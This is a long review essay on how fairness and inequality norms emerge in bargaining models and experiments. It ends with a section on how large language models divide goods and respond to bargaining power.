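They chose these runs to show which outcomes are possible, and did not count how often each one occurs. Bruner's figures suggest that unequal outcomes are common, though those figures come from a different learning process and less extreme demands.

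Equal division has the advantage in the very long run. If memories are long and the population is much larger still, equal division within and between groups is the only stochastically stable state. This is partly because someone used to equal shares gives in and demands 3 only if more than 40% of remembered opponents demanded 7, whereas the threshold for giving up a share of 7 is, as before, only about 29%. With a memory of 20 bargains, six unusual demands can undo the habit of taking 7, but it takes more than eight to undo equal sharing.

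The survey *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) summarises the model by this long-run result. But reaching equal division can take far too long for the result to matter. When ten people without tags remember 13 bargains and make random demands 10% of the time, they take more than 100,000 periods on average to move from the fractious state to equal division. This time grows exponentially with memory length and population size. Unequal norms between groups last even longer. Axtell and colleagues could not measure how long, because the switch to equality happened too rarely even with ten people in each group and a memory of ten bargains.

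### Does learning create inequality or preserve it?

In *Impact of tag recognition in economic decisions*, Poza, Villafáñez and Pajares rebuilt the model and got the same results, with and without tags. They then tested how far the results depended on the payoffs and on people choosing the best reply to what they remember.

*Persistence of discrimination* (Weisbuch, 2017) poses a more substantial challenge. Its agents track how much each of their own demands has earned, rather than what their opponents did. Older results gradually count for less, and agents usually choose demands with better records. The norm in which one group takes 7 from the other is stable in this model too, but the groups reached it only if their initial preferences leaned that way. Weisbuch concludes that learning can strengthen and preserve discrimination but doesn't create it from an unbiased start, and suggests that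 wars and invasions often supply the initial bias.

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as an unbiased start. Bruner picks the initial mix of demands in each group at random, so one group may begin with many more high demanders than the other. Neither group is favoured on average across runs, but one probably is in any single run. Weisbuch draws each person's preferences at random from a given range. With 100 people in each group, most individual differences cancel out, so two groups with the same range start out almost identical. Both models seem consistent with the idea that learning amplifies an early difference between groups. They differ in how large that difference is likely to be, which in real societies depends on their history.

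Weisbuch also never found a fractious state in which people keep switching between high and low demands, and suspects that the original model produced one because its rate of random choices was constant. Lasting mixtures of demands did occur, but each person stuck to one demand.

Location can lead equal agents into unequal roles, as tags can. In *Lattice Dynamics of Inequity* (2018), Weisbuch placed these agents on a grid, where each bargained only with its nearest neighbours. Some areas settled on equal division. Others formed a chessboard pattern in which everyone who demanded 7 had four neighbours who demanded 3. On Alexander and Skyrms's grid, where agents copied successful neighbours, equal division almost always took over. Weisbuch's agents learned only from their own earnings, so neighbours could settle into different roles.

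### Why minorities often settle for less

If one group is smaller, the two groups are no longer equally likely to end up favored. Suppose that 20% of people are green, the rest are blue, and everyone meets at random. Greens then deal with blues in 80% of their bargains, while blues deal with greens in only 20% of theirs. How well a strategy does against the other group therefore matters four times as much to a green as to a blue, so greens adapt to blues faster than blues adapt to greens.

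Fast learning is often a disadvantage in bargaining. When people make demands roughly at random, a low demand is attractive because it always succeeds. The minority learns faster, so it starts making low demands while the majority has barely changed its behaviour, and the majority then learns to make high ones. In Bruner's simulations, a minority of 1% ended up with the smaller share in about 62% of runs and with the larger share in less than 7%.

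Bruner calls this the cultural Red King effect. Under the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, species gain by evolving quickly. Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann used the name "Red King" for cases where the slower species gains. O'Connor (2017), in *The Cultural Red King Effect*, compares it to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. The majority gets a similar advantage without planning it, because it has little reason to pay attention to the minority. Young's result that better-informed groups get more has the same explanation, since they too are slower to give in.

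O'Connor found the effect in simulations of people who bargain from memory, but also found that it can reverse, depending on how extreme the possible demands are. The table shows what each demand earns on average against opponents who choose at random, as they do at the start of these simulations.

| Possible demands | Low demand earns | Middle demand earns | High demand earns | Group that gains from the difference in size |
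|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 3.3 | 2 | Majority |
| 3, 5, 7 | 3 | 3.3 | 2.3 | Majority |
| 2, 5, 8 | 2 | 3.3 | 2.7 | Minority |
| 1, 5, 9 | 1 | 3.3 | 3 | Minority |

In the last two rows, a low demand yields so little that it is better to risk a high one. The minority learns this faster, and the majority adapts to it. The minority's advantage is smaller than the majority's in the first two rows, because equal division is the most common result when the alternatives are extreme. With nine possible demands, from 1 to 9 units, the minority again gained slightly.

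Risk aversion can turn this advantage into a disadvantage. O'Connor modeled it with a utility function in which each additional unit adds less than the one before. At the start of the 2-5-8 game, demanding 2 is then worth about 3.3 in utility and demanding 8 only about 2.2, and the majority again gains the advantage. O'Connor cites evidence that people with fewer assets are more risk-averse, so the effect should be worst for minorities that are already poor.

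Suspicion of strangers has a similar effect. In one version, people who had never met a member of the other group were more likely to open with a high demand. In the 3-5-7 game with a majority of 90%, stronger suspicion raised the majority's chance of ending up with 7 from 20% to about 85%. Both groups were equally suspicious, but the minority was quicker to respond to the majority's high demands. Minorities also did worse if people carried a norm that already disadvantaged them into a new setting, such as a workplace that had previously employed only the majority.

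These results depend on the minority learning faster. Bruner found no such effect in a model where both groups revise their behaviour at the same rate, however often they meet. The effect persists when people spend more time with their own group. If both groups in the example above cut their dealings with each other by a fifth, greens meet blues in 64% of their bargains and blues meet greens in 16% of theirs, so the ratio is still four to one. O'Connor reports in *Dynamics of Inequity* that a laboratory experiment also supports the effect.

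### Unequal rewards for joint work

When people divide something they have produced together, many think that those who did more should get more. Cochran and O'Connor (2019), in *Inequality and inequity in the emergence of conventions*, tested whether groups would learn to follow this principle. In their game, two players first choose how hard to work. Shirking leaves a player with free time worth 6 units, working leaves 5 and toiling leaves 4. The project succeeds if both work or at least one toils. The players then divide 10 units by each demanding 4, 5 or 6.

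Cochran and O'Connor call an outcome equitable if equal work brings equal pay and harder work brings more. The table shows how often two groups reached each convention under the replicator dynamics. In the first version, people fix their demands in advance. In the second, they can base their demands on how hard their partner worked.

| Convention between the groups | Total payoffs, including free time | Demands fixed in advance | Demands can depend on work |
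|---|---|---|---|
| Both work, equal pay (equitable) | 10, 10 | 20% | 31% |
| One shirks for low pay, the other toils for high pay (equitable) | 10, 10 | 11% | 3% |
| Both work, unequal pay | 9, 11 | 17% | 4% |
| One shirks, the other toils, equal pay | 11, 9 | 33% | 46% |
| One shirks for high pay, the other toils for low pay | 12, 8 | 19% | 6% |

In the first version, more than two thirds of runs ended in an inequitable convention. We would expect roughly that share if equity had no effect on which convention the groups learned, because only three of the game's nine equilibria are equitable. There are nine because every convention except the first has a mirror image in which the groups swap roles.

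Fewer runs ended inequitably when people could respond to each other's work, but 56% still did. In another 9%, some members of one group worked harder than others, and the other group learned to leave more for the harder workers. When Cochran and O'Connor replaced imitation with learning from memory in a population of ten, about half of the runs were equitable. Making the joint product more valuable also led to more equitable runs, but even when it was worth 400 units, only 44% were equitable.

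By contrast, in a single population without groups, everyone came to work and demand equal pay 60% of the time. Cochran and O'Connor explain this by symmetry. People who look alike cannot agree on who should work and who should shirk, so the safest way to avoid wasted effort is for everyone to do the same. A tag that marks group membership removes this difficulty. Once one group always works, its extra work could be a reason to pay it more, but group membership coordinates demands just as well.

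### Can we infer power from a norm?

Suppose that in some society blues take 7 and greens take 3, and both groups regard this as normal. Blues may have more to fall back on, may have had more in the past, or may outnumber greens. Or the groups may be equal in every way, and the norm may come from a run of bargains that happened to favor blues. The norm would look the same in each case, so its stability is not evidence that it is fair or that it reflects a balance of power.

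This limits what we can conclude from Binmore's claim that fairness norms drift towards the Nash bargaining solution. For two groups with no fallbacks, that solution is 5–5, which matches the long-run result of Axtell and colleagues. But a norm reflects the present balance of power only if it has had time to adjust, and in these models that can take longer than any society lasts.

Comparing societies could help distinguish between the explanations. If chance alone decided who gets more, each group should come out ahead about equally often. Cochran and O'Connor point out that women across many cultures do more of the total work of supporting a household. Chance is a poor explanation for such a consistent pattern, and so is group size, since women are not a small minority. Tags can explain why an unequal norm was possible and why it lasts, but something else, such as a difference in power,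 has to explain why women so often get the worse side of it.

### Tags that people can change or misread

A rule such as "blues take 7" works only if people can tell who is blue. In *Fairness and Signaling in Bargaining Games*, Popa-Wyatt, Muhlenbernd and colleagues studied what happens when people can't always tell. They simulated 50 blues and 50 reds who could demand 4, 5 or 6, and usually gave blues a better fallback, which makes unequal norms more likely.

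In the first model, people occasionally copied the tag of someone from either group. Equal division became much more common, even when the groups had equal fallbacks. Reds who were heading for the small share did better by adopting the blue tag, and once enough of them had done so, the tag no longer showed who would accept 4. Equal division was likely if only reds could change tags, but if only blues could, they kept a distinctive tag and usually got the larger share.

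In the second model, people could not choose their tags but sometimes displayed the wrong one. Blues had a fallback of 3 and reds had none. The table shows how often the groups reached equal division, with the frequency of the norm favouring blues in brackets.

| How often the unreliable group shows the other's tag | Only reds are unreliable | Only blues are unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 26% (72%) | 26% (72%) |
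| A quarter of the time | 43% (56%) | 88% (10%) |
| Half of the time | 52% (46%) | 92% (3%) |

Mistaking blues for reds did much more to promote equality than mistaking reds for blues. A blue who makes high demands but looks red tends to face high demands from both blues and reds, and ends up with only the fallback. When a red is mistaken for a blue, blues ask for less and the bargain still succeeds, so blues lose little. The minority effect is also sensitive to mistakes. In Bruner's simulations, equal division became overwhelmingly likely when people misread tags more than about 5% of the time.

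A group that benefits from an unequal norm therefore has reason to want fixed markers, both so that others can reliably recognise its members and so that the disadvantaged can't pass as members. Popa-Wyatt and colleagues suggest this may help explain why oppressive regimes so often police how people present themselves. They mention sumptuary laws, which kept marginalised racial groups from dressing in ways that could obscure their race. These laws fit the models, but the simulations can't show that lawmakers had this purpose.

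The same reasoning suggests ways to weaken unfair norms. People can change their dress more easily than their accent, and their accent more easily than their skin colour, so some groups can blur their tags much more than others. Groups under the harshest rules often have the least freedom to try. Institutions can instead hide the tags, as orchestras do with anonymous auditions. Popa-Wyatt and colleagues don't recommend abolishing the categories, partly because societies may need to recognise a group to remedy past injustice against it. In their models, making tags less reliable is often enough for equal division to become the usual outcome.

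## How well do the models fit human behaviour?

When two people in the same position divide a sum of money, they nearly always split it equally, as most of the models predict. This is weak evidence for any one model, because Nash's symmetry condition, Skyrms's evolving populations, Binmore's original position and a taste for equality all lead to an equal split. The theories predict different outcomes when experimenters give one player a fallback, train a group in an unfamiliar way of sharing, or let one player make a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

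### Dividing money between equals

Alexander and Skyrms write that people who divide a dollar in the laboratory "always split equally", though not always in more complicated games where the players' positions obviously differ. In the earliest of the three experiments they cite, from 1974, Rudy Nydegger and Guillermo Owen had pairs of students bargain over a dollar. In another condition, the pairs divided chips worth twice as much to one player as to the other, and they equalised the money rather than the chips. If utility is proportional to money, this conflicts with the Nash bargaining solution, which ignores the scale of each player's utility and would have given each player half the chips.

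In 1979, Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf had players bargain over lottery tickets for cash prizes. Players who knew only their own prize tended to share the tickets equally, but when they knew that the prizes differed, agreements moved towards equal expected winnings. People seem to compare their gains with each other's, which Binmore's rules require but Nash's conditions rule out.

The third experiment tests the evolutionary models more directly. Van Huyck, Battalio and colleagues (1995), in *On the Origin of Convention*, recruited 172 students for 14 sessions. In each round, two anonymous players chose between a 60–40, a 50–50 and a 40–60 division of a dollar, and were paid only if they chose the same one. This is stricter than the demand game, which also pays players whose claims add up to less than the dollar. Players were randomly paired again each round. In some sessions everyone belonged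 to one population, while in others half the players were permanently "row" players and half "column" players, which gave them a meaningless group tag.

Another change in most sessions was that a player who asked for 60 cents got 30 cents even if the two choices did not match.

| Version | Sessions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No safe option, two groups | 2 | All 70 of the final pairings split equally |
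| Safe option, one population | 4 | Nobody chose equal division by the end, and no convention formed |
| Safe option, two groups | 8 | One group got the larger share in five sessions, and no convention formed in three |

In the plain game, most players chose equal division from the first few rounds. They probably brought the convention with them, so we can learn little from these sessions about how it arose. When the safe option was added, equal division soon died out because few players expected enough opponents to ask for 50. At least 60% had to do so for asking for 50 to pay better than asking for 60. In the single population, people earned about 35 cents a round instead of the 50 they could have had.

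The sessions with two groups support the claim that an arbitrary tag is enough to produce an unequal norm. Once one side mostly asks for 60, the other side does better by settling for 40 than by also playing safe. In the five sessions with an unequal convention, the favoured players earned between 6 and 14 cents more per round than the others. However, in two of these sessions, only about half of the disadvantaged side had settled for 40 by the end. The column players were also the favoured side in all five sessions, so something about the layout of the payoff table may have favoured them at the start.

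The replicator dynamics did moderately well. Given the choices in the first five rounds, it correctly predicted the winning side in the five sessions where a convention formed, but it also predicted a convention in the three where none did. In the single-population sessions, it predicted that a seventh of the players would ask for 40, and about a quarter did. Van Huyck and colleagues conclude that people learned from experience roughly as such models assume, but their data cannot distinguish the replicator rule from rival models.

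### Does a fallback help if nobody would use it?

In the models of unequal power, bargainers with something to fall back on tend to get more. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, tested whether this is true of an outside option, a payoff that a bargainer can get only by walking away. The conventional method treats the option as the disagreement point in the Nash bargaining solution. A strategic analysis of offers and counter-offers implies instead that the option makes no difference unless the bargainer would really take it. The table applies both methods to a division of 10 units.

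| Player 1's outside option | Option as disagreement point | Strategic prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6–4 | 5–5 |
| 4 | 7–3 | 5–5 |
| 6 | 8–2 | 6–4 |

A player who has been offered 5 cannot credibly threaten to leave for 4. If leaving would bring 6, the threat is credible, and the other player has to offer 6 but no more. The experiment's results fit this strategic prediction better than the conventional one.

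This matters for the power models because many real fallbacks are outside options. In the housework example, the strategic analysis implies that prospects after a divorce matter only if one spouse would otherwise prefer to leave. The demand-game models assume that incompatible demands end the bargain at once and leave both players with their fallbacks. The result does not refute these models, but it limits them to cases where a failed demand does end the bargain, or where the fallback is what people live on while they hold out.

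Later experiments also find that power affects outcomes less than the formulas suggest. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position*, call it a recurring puzzle that people make too little use of a strong position. They studied both the demand game and free-form bargaining, and their subjects earned their disagreement payoffs, whereas most earlier experimenters had assigned them. Lu and Stancsics (2024), in *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining*, let three players bargain freely over who would join a coalition and how to share the surplus. More powerful players earned more, but only when the others could credibly be left out of the coalition, and the shares were considerably less unequal than the theory predicted.

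People also agree on compromises that the Nash solution rules out. Hey and Suckling (2006) gave pairs of players three alternatives, one that favoured the first player, one that favoured the second, and a third in between. Nash's conditions exclude the middle alternative in their set-up, but the pairs agreed on it fairly often.

### Training people to share differently

If fairness norms are conventions, it should be possible to replace one with another, and people should come to think the replacement fair. In *Focal Points and Bargaining* (1993), Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues tried to do this in about half an hour. They recruited 252 students in groups of 12. Each student played 10 practice games against robots and then 40 real games against other members of the group, taking each role about half the time. The payoffs were lottery tickets for a $10 prize.

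The players made demands as in the demand game, but player 1 could get up to 10 tickets and player 2 only up to 5. Giving one player another ticket usually took more or less than one ticket from the other. Four well-known bargaining solutions therefore corresponded to different agreements. In the main treatments, the robots moved towards one of these solutions so that each group learned to expect it. The last two columns show how far, in tickets, the groups' typical claims then were from that solution.

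| Solution the robots taught | Payoffs (player 1, player 2) | Groups | Distance at start of real games | Distance at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 4.1, 4.1 | 5 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| Equal fractions of each player's maximum | 6.8, 3.4 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 8.4, 2.9 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Largest total | 9.9, 2.1 | 5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The training worked at first, so whatever norms the students brought were easy to displace. But the groups trained on equal gains or the largest total later moved away from those outcomes, because the design let pairs of claims slightly beyond the limit succeed with some probability. This left only a range of outcomes near the Nash solution as exact equilibria. Near the equal-gains outcome, for example, player 1 could ask for noticeably more at little risk. By the end, a typical player could gain only about a third of a penny per game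 by changing their claim.

After the games, the students said what they thought a fair division would be. The typical answer in a group closely followed what the group had ended up doing, which explained 73% of the variation in answers between groups. Self-serving bias is an unlikely explanation, because everyone had played both roles. But an individual's own last claim explained only 14% of the variation in what individuals called fair. When asked whether people in this situation ought to "play fair" or may use whatever bargaining power they have, only 35% of the students chose fairness.

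The experiment is good evidence that norms have to be equilibria to last, and that ideas of fairness can follow practice. It supports Binmore's more specific predictions less clearly. As his argument about deals without enforcement implies, the largest-total rule broke down, even though the players swapped roles and so would all have earned most on average under it. But the equal-gains rule, which that argument favours when social indices are equal, broke down too. Its breakdown is consistent with his view that norms drift towards the Nash solution in the long run. However, groups that started from equal gains ended with player 1 getting between 6.35 and 7.2 tickets, well short of 8.4, so their starting point still affected the outcome after 40 games.

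Binmore and colleagues also acknowledge that the screen display may have prompted the behaviour they observed, because it showed players what each claim would earn against the others' latest demands. They removed the earnings indicator for five more groups trained on equal gains, and those groups moved just as far from equal gains, although they could still see the others' demands. The review *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* raises a different difficulty, which is that a precedent set in the laboratory can persist partly because people come to feel entitled to it. The same behaviour may therefore result from a convention or from a moral judgement.

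### Ultimatums and the taste for equality

Most of the dispute about people's motives concerns the ultimatum game, where a refused offer leaves both players with nothing. In industrial societies, proposers often offer half, and responders usually refuse very small offers. If players cared only about money and thought ahead, responders would accept any positive offer, and proposers would offer almost nothing.

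Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that many people dislike inequality, and dislike it most when they are behind. In their model, a person's utility is

own share − α × (amount by which they are behind) − β × (amount by which they are ahead)

A responder offered 2 units out of 10 would be 6 behind, so accepting is worth 2 − 6α. If α is above 1/3, this is negative and the responder refuses. A proposer who keeps 7 units is 4 ahead and gets 7 − 4β, which is worse than an even split if β is above 1/2. But a completely selfish proposer may also offer half for fear of a refusal, so an even offer is weak evidence about β.

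Binmore and Shaked argued in 2010 that this way of explaining experiments left too much freedom in choosing α and β, and that its supporters claimed more than the data supported. Fehr and Schmidt rejected the criticism in a published reply. Binmore instead proposes that people bring habits from repeated everyday dealings into laboratory games where those habits no longer benefit them. He compares them to a sailor who steps ashore and still walks as if the ground were rolling. Andreozzi (2022), in *Ken Binmore*, reviews this side of the debate sympathetically.

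A small version of the ultimatum game shows why such a habit could last even among selfish people. The proposer can offer either 2 euros out of 4 or only 1. Suppose that 90% of proposers offer 2, and 90% of responders would refuse 1. A proposer who switches to the low offer earns an average of 0.30 euros instead of 2. A responder who starts accepting low offers gains 1 euro in a tenth of the games, an average of 0.10. So proposers have a strong reason to keep making fair offers, while responders have little reason to start accepting low ones. Under the replicator dynamics, the population can settle where everyone makes fair offers and at least a third of responders would refuse unfair ones.

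Joseph Henrich and colleagues had people play the ultimatum game in fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the total to more than half. Among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, offers were low and people almost never refused them. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea sometimes refused offers of more than half. The researchers connected these refusals with local customs in which accepting a large gift creates obligations. Offers tended to be higher where people traded more in markets and depended more on cooperation outside the family.

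Binmore takes these results as support for the view that people play from habit. He argues that the equilibrium a society uses in everyday life should predict how its members first play an unfamiliar game. The variation counts against a taste for equality that all humans share to the same degree, but it is less of a problem for the view that people acquire different tastes as they grow up. Learned tastes and learned habits would both vary between societies, so to tell them apart we need to see how play changes as people gain experience.

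If people have a real taste for fairness, they should keep paying for it as they repeat a game, whereas a misplaced habit should fade. The ultimatum game can't distinguish the two, because fair offers and refusals of unfair ones form an equilibrium even for selfish players. Public goods games provide a better test. Each member of a group decides how much money to put into a shared pot, which the experimenter enlarges and divides equally. Each member earns the most by contributing nothing, whatever the others do. People contribute a lot at first, but with repetition their contributions fall close to zero unless they can punish those who don't contribute.

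The decline in contributions fits Binmore's view, but it has another explanation. When researchers ask people how much they would give depending on what others give, more than half say they would give more when others give more, and about 30% say they would never contribute. People who want to reciprocate will stop giving after they meet free riders. This also explains why contributions jump back up when the experimenter forms new groups, which is hard to understand if people have simply learned that giving doesn't pay.

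Andreozzi describes two later experiments that weaken the case for reciprocity. In one, by Maxwell Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2016), many people "reciprocated" contributions from computers, even though they knew the computers would gain nothing from the money. This suggests that some had misunderstood the game. In the other, Andreozzi and colleagues (2020) asked people in every round, instead of only at the start, how willing they were to match others' contributions. Most people were willing at first, but about 60% were purely selfish by the tenth round.

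That leaves a large minority who were not purely selfish, even after practice. Learning and confusion seem to explain more of the generosity in these games than Fehr and Schmidt's side supposed, but not all of it. A taste for equality is also compatible with an evolutionary explanation, since Torsell's model shows how evolution could favour one. The disagreement about bargaining norms is mostly over what happens when fairness lowers a player's own payoff and nobody can punish unfairness. In the ultimatum game, both sides can explain why a fair norm persists.

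### Do minorities learn to ask for less?

In *On the emergence of minority disadvantage*, Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin (2019) ran an experiment with 112 people to look for the cultural Red King effect, the tendency of minorities to adapt faster and settle for less. In each of 14 sessions, they randomly assigned six people to a majority and two to a minority, and paired people only with members of the other group. Each minority member played in all 100 rounds, while each majority member played in about 33.

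The players could demand only 4 or 6 units out of 10. Mohseni and colleagues left out the equal demand of 5 because they expected people to be strongly drawn to it. They also didn't tell the players about the groups, so prejudice and group loyalty couldn't affect their demands.

| Share of demands that were low | Minority | Majority | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 20 rounds | – | – | 0.02 |
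| Last 20 rounds | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

Both groups made almost the same demands at first, and the minority then came to ask for less, as the theory predicts. By the end, the minority made low demands more often than the majority in nine of the 14 sessions, and by more than 25 percentage points in seven of those. The majority made low demands more often by that margin in only one session. Results varied widely between sessions. In one, the minority always demanded 4 and the majority almost always demanded 6, while in another the majority made low demands 71% of the time and the minority only 30%.

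The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the experiment had only a 58% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Mohseni and colleagues call the result suggestive, not conclusive. The model also predicts that everyone in a group will make the same demand, but many majority members kept demanding 4 even when the minority had become accommodating, perhaps because they disliked inequality or preferred a safe payoff.

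The experiments by Mohseni and colleagues and by Van Huyck and colleagues both support the idea that groups can develop unequal norms without differing in wealth or ability. But Mohseni and colleagues removed the equal option, and Van Huyck and colleagues made it too risky. In the plain divide-the-dollar game, meaningless labels did not disrupt equal division. The laboratory evidence therefore suggests that labels can lead to unequal norms when people have no established habit of sharing equally, or when that habit has already broken down.

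### What foragers can tell us

Laboratory subjects have already learned norms, so researchers have also looked for evidence about the conditions in which humans evolved. Many recent foraging societies share food widely, especially meat from large animals. In *The Evolution of Fairness Norms* (1998), Binmore accepts that there is strong evidence that these societies come close to giving according to ability and receiving according to need. He argues that kinship and reciprocity together can explain this if those who don't share lose the cooperation of the rest, in reply to others who had argued that neither could.

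Sharing by need differs from the equal split in Skyrms's models, since a hungry family may get more than the hunter who made the kill. The explanation of sharing as insurance fits this pattern better. But Binmore describes the resulting arrangements as "quasi-utilitarian", which is consistent with his later theory only if peer pressure within the band counts as outside enforcement.

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm gave the best-known account of how foragers remain equal. He argued that humans, like other apes, have some tendency to dominate, and that equality lasts because the rest of the group unites against anyone who tries. Group members may criticise or ridicule a boastful hunter, ignore a would-be leader's orders, move away, or in extreme cases expel or kill a bully. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy because the weaker members together dominate the strong.

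If Boehm is right, equality among foragers is an equilibrium that people actively maintain, and it doesn't require everyone to dislike inequality. It also depends on people's power to act together, which two-person models leave out. A strong man may beat any other man in a fight but still lose to five of them, so his strength gives him little advantage in bargaining with the group. Weapons probably helped maintain equality, since they make even a strong person vulnerable to an ambush.

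How far back this goes is uncertain. Binmore himself questions whether modern foragers have social contracts like those of our prehistoric ancestors. Modern foragers have lived alongside farmers and states, often on land that farmers did not want. Where food was abundant and people could store it, some foragers had chiefs and slaves, as on the Pacific Northwest coast of North America. Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki argued in 2022 that late Pleistocene societies, before farming, were probably much more varied than the picture of small, mobile, egalitarian bands suggests.

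Seabright points out that even the societies that share material goods most equally can have considerable differences in status, which Binmore does not discuss. Seabright still thinks our moral capacities must have evolved among foragers, because the 10,000 years since farming began are too short for much genetic change. But if those foragers lived in many kinds of society, we cannot infer from today's bands that evolution shaped us specifically for equal sharing. These doubts most weaken Binmore's inference that our ancestors had no leaders who could choose an equilibrium for everyone. They weaken the insurance explanation less, since even people of unequal rank can benefit from sharing food when hunting is uncertain.

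## How do today's language models divide things when they bargain?

Large language models are AI systems trained to predict human-written text, and developers usually train them further to be helpful. The human-written text contains many descriptions of fair sharing and textbook solutions to the ultimatum game. A model may therefore split things equally even if no model, unlike the half demanders in Skyrms's populations, ever gained by doing so. The experiments below tested models as their developers released them, before they had learned anything from each other.

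### Are models fairer than people?

Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, reviewed fifteen studies that compare models with people in strategic games. The models were mostly fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium play than people. This is a loose pattern, because fairness and equilibrium play can conflict, as they do for selfish players in the ultimatum game. According to Teo's table, two of the fifteen studies had no human data, and most of the models named date from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 era.

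The review also says little about how large the differences are, because Teo could rarely extract comparable effect sizes from the published abstracts. The clearest figure comes from Brookins and DeBacker, who found that GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, compared with 37% for people. There is no similar figure for shares in bargaining.

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games. Anthropic's Claude models offered 40% to 50% in the ultimatum game, where people offer about 40% on average, while OpenAI's newest models offered less. In the demand game, the Claude models asked for only 32% to 41%. If both players did this, they would leave 18% to 36% of the total unclaimed, so each could have asked for more.

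Cooperation varied much more between models, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and changed quickly between generations. Among OpenAI's smaller models it fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's it rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. The estimates for the nine most capable models are less precise, because Affonso ran each of their games only once against each opponent, and the opponents were fixed strategies.

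Small models differ just as widely in the offers they make. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested twelve models that anyone can download, and their average ultimatum offers ranged from 20% to 60%. Only one matched the human average closely enough to pass a statistical test. We can therefore infer little about language models in general from one model's result.

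### When an even split is a mistake

An even split of goods can be worse for everyone than an uneven one. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) had two agents divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. In its main example, agent 1 gets 2 points per unit of A and 1 per unit of B, while agent 2 gets 1 point per unit of A and 2 per unit of B. If they split both goods evenly, each gets 150 points. If agent 1 takes all of A and agent 2 takes all of B, each gets 200. That division is the Nash bargaining solution, and both of Binmore's rules also select it when the social indices are equal.

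Albayaydh and Zhao had two of Meta's models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout, bargain in free conversation. When the models reached agreement, they got 75% and 76% of the largest possible total on average, close to the 75% that an even split would give in the main example. Not every pair split everything evenly; one agreed to give one side 60 units of A and 40 of B. When the agents had to exchange offers in a fixed format, Llama 4 Scout's average rose to about 84%, but Llama 3.1 8B's hardly changed.

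*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) uses the term "perfunctory fairness" for equal requests that models make as a shortcut. In its negotiations over shared resources, both agents asked for the same amount in 12.5% of rounds, and in almost half of those rounds another division would have been better for them jointly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made equal requests somewhat more often than GPT-5 Mini.

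In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) paired 23 models in four cooperative games, including a demand game over one dollar. Pairs did better across these games when their internal representations of text were more alike. Similar models may expect similar demands, which could explain the result, but the study measured general similarity rather than agreement about what is fair.

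### Similar totals from different strategies

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, compared how people and models trade. They put 216 people into groups of three and gave everyone coloured chips. For most colours, players knew only what a chip was worth to themselves, and they could gain by swapping chips they valued little for ones they valued more. The researchers then replayed the games with separate groups of GPT-4o agents, Gemini 1.5 Pro agents, and Bayesian agents, which are programs written to estimate the other players' values and propose the most profitable trade.

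| Group | Share of the possible gains | Typical proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agents | 74–80% | Ask for more chips than they give; others often refuse |
| People | 59% | Swap equal numbers of chips |
| GPT-4o | 62% | Give more chips than they ask for; others usually accept |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42–45% | Similar to GPT-4o |

The figures for people and GPT-4o are for games with three colours, and the ranges cover games with two, three and four. People and GPT-4o gained almost the same amount in total, but people kept to a visible standard of fairness while GPT-4o made concessions. Equality in the number of chips is the only kind that everyone can check, though it does not mean equal gains, because the chips are worth different amounts to different players.

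Qian and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's concessions come partly from training on cooperative conversations. The group lost little from these concessions because they went to other GPT-4o agents. Each group had only one kind of player, so we don't know how much a Bayesian agent would have taken from a GPT-4o agent. Both language models date from 2024, and newer ones may well trade differently.

### Do shares follow the fallback?

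Under the Nash solution, a seller with a better fallback should get a higher price. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Rationalis?* with a house sale in which the seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. They had four OpenAI models bargain against copies of themselves, and changed the instructions to make one side strong, with a good alternative and little time pressure, or weak, with a poor alternative and a lot of time pressure. In an earlier experiment with the same price limits, people typically settled at the midpoint of $230,000. The table shows the models' median price in thousands of dollars.

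| Situation | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | 232.5 | 235 | 225 | 226.3 |
| Weak seller | 232.5 | 235 | 225 | 235 |
| Strong buyer | 230 | 235 | 225 | 235 |
| Weak buyer | 233.8 | 235 | 225 | 233.8 |

The wording of the task affected these models' prices more than bargaining power did. Two of the models settled at the same price in all four situations, and o4-mini sold for more when the seller was weak. Only GPT-4.1-mini's price changed in the expected direction, and only when the buyer's position changed. When the instructions left out the details of the house and the neighbourhood, GPT-4.1-mini settled at 225 every time.

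Bin Tareaf varied the fallback more precisely. Models responding in an ultimatum game over 100 points saw a fixed series of offers, first with nothing guaranteed if they refused and then with a guaranteed 40 points. In the second version, they should refuse anything below 40. Only R1-Distill, the one model trained specifically to reason, did so almost every time. Two others raised the lowest offer they would accept part of the way toward 40, and two lowered it. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even 10 points when refusing would have brought 40.

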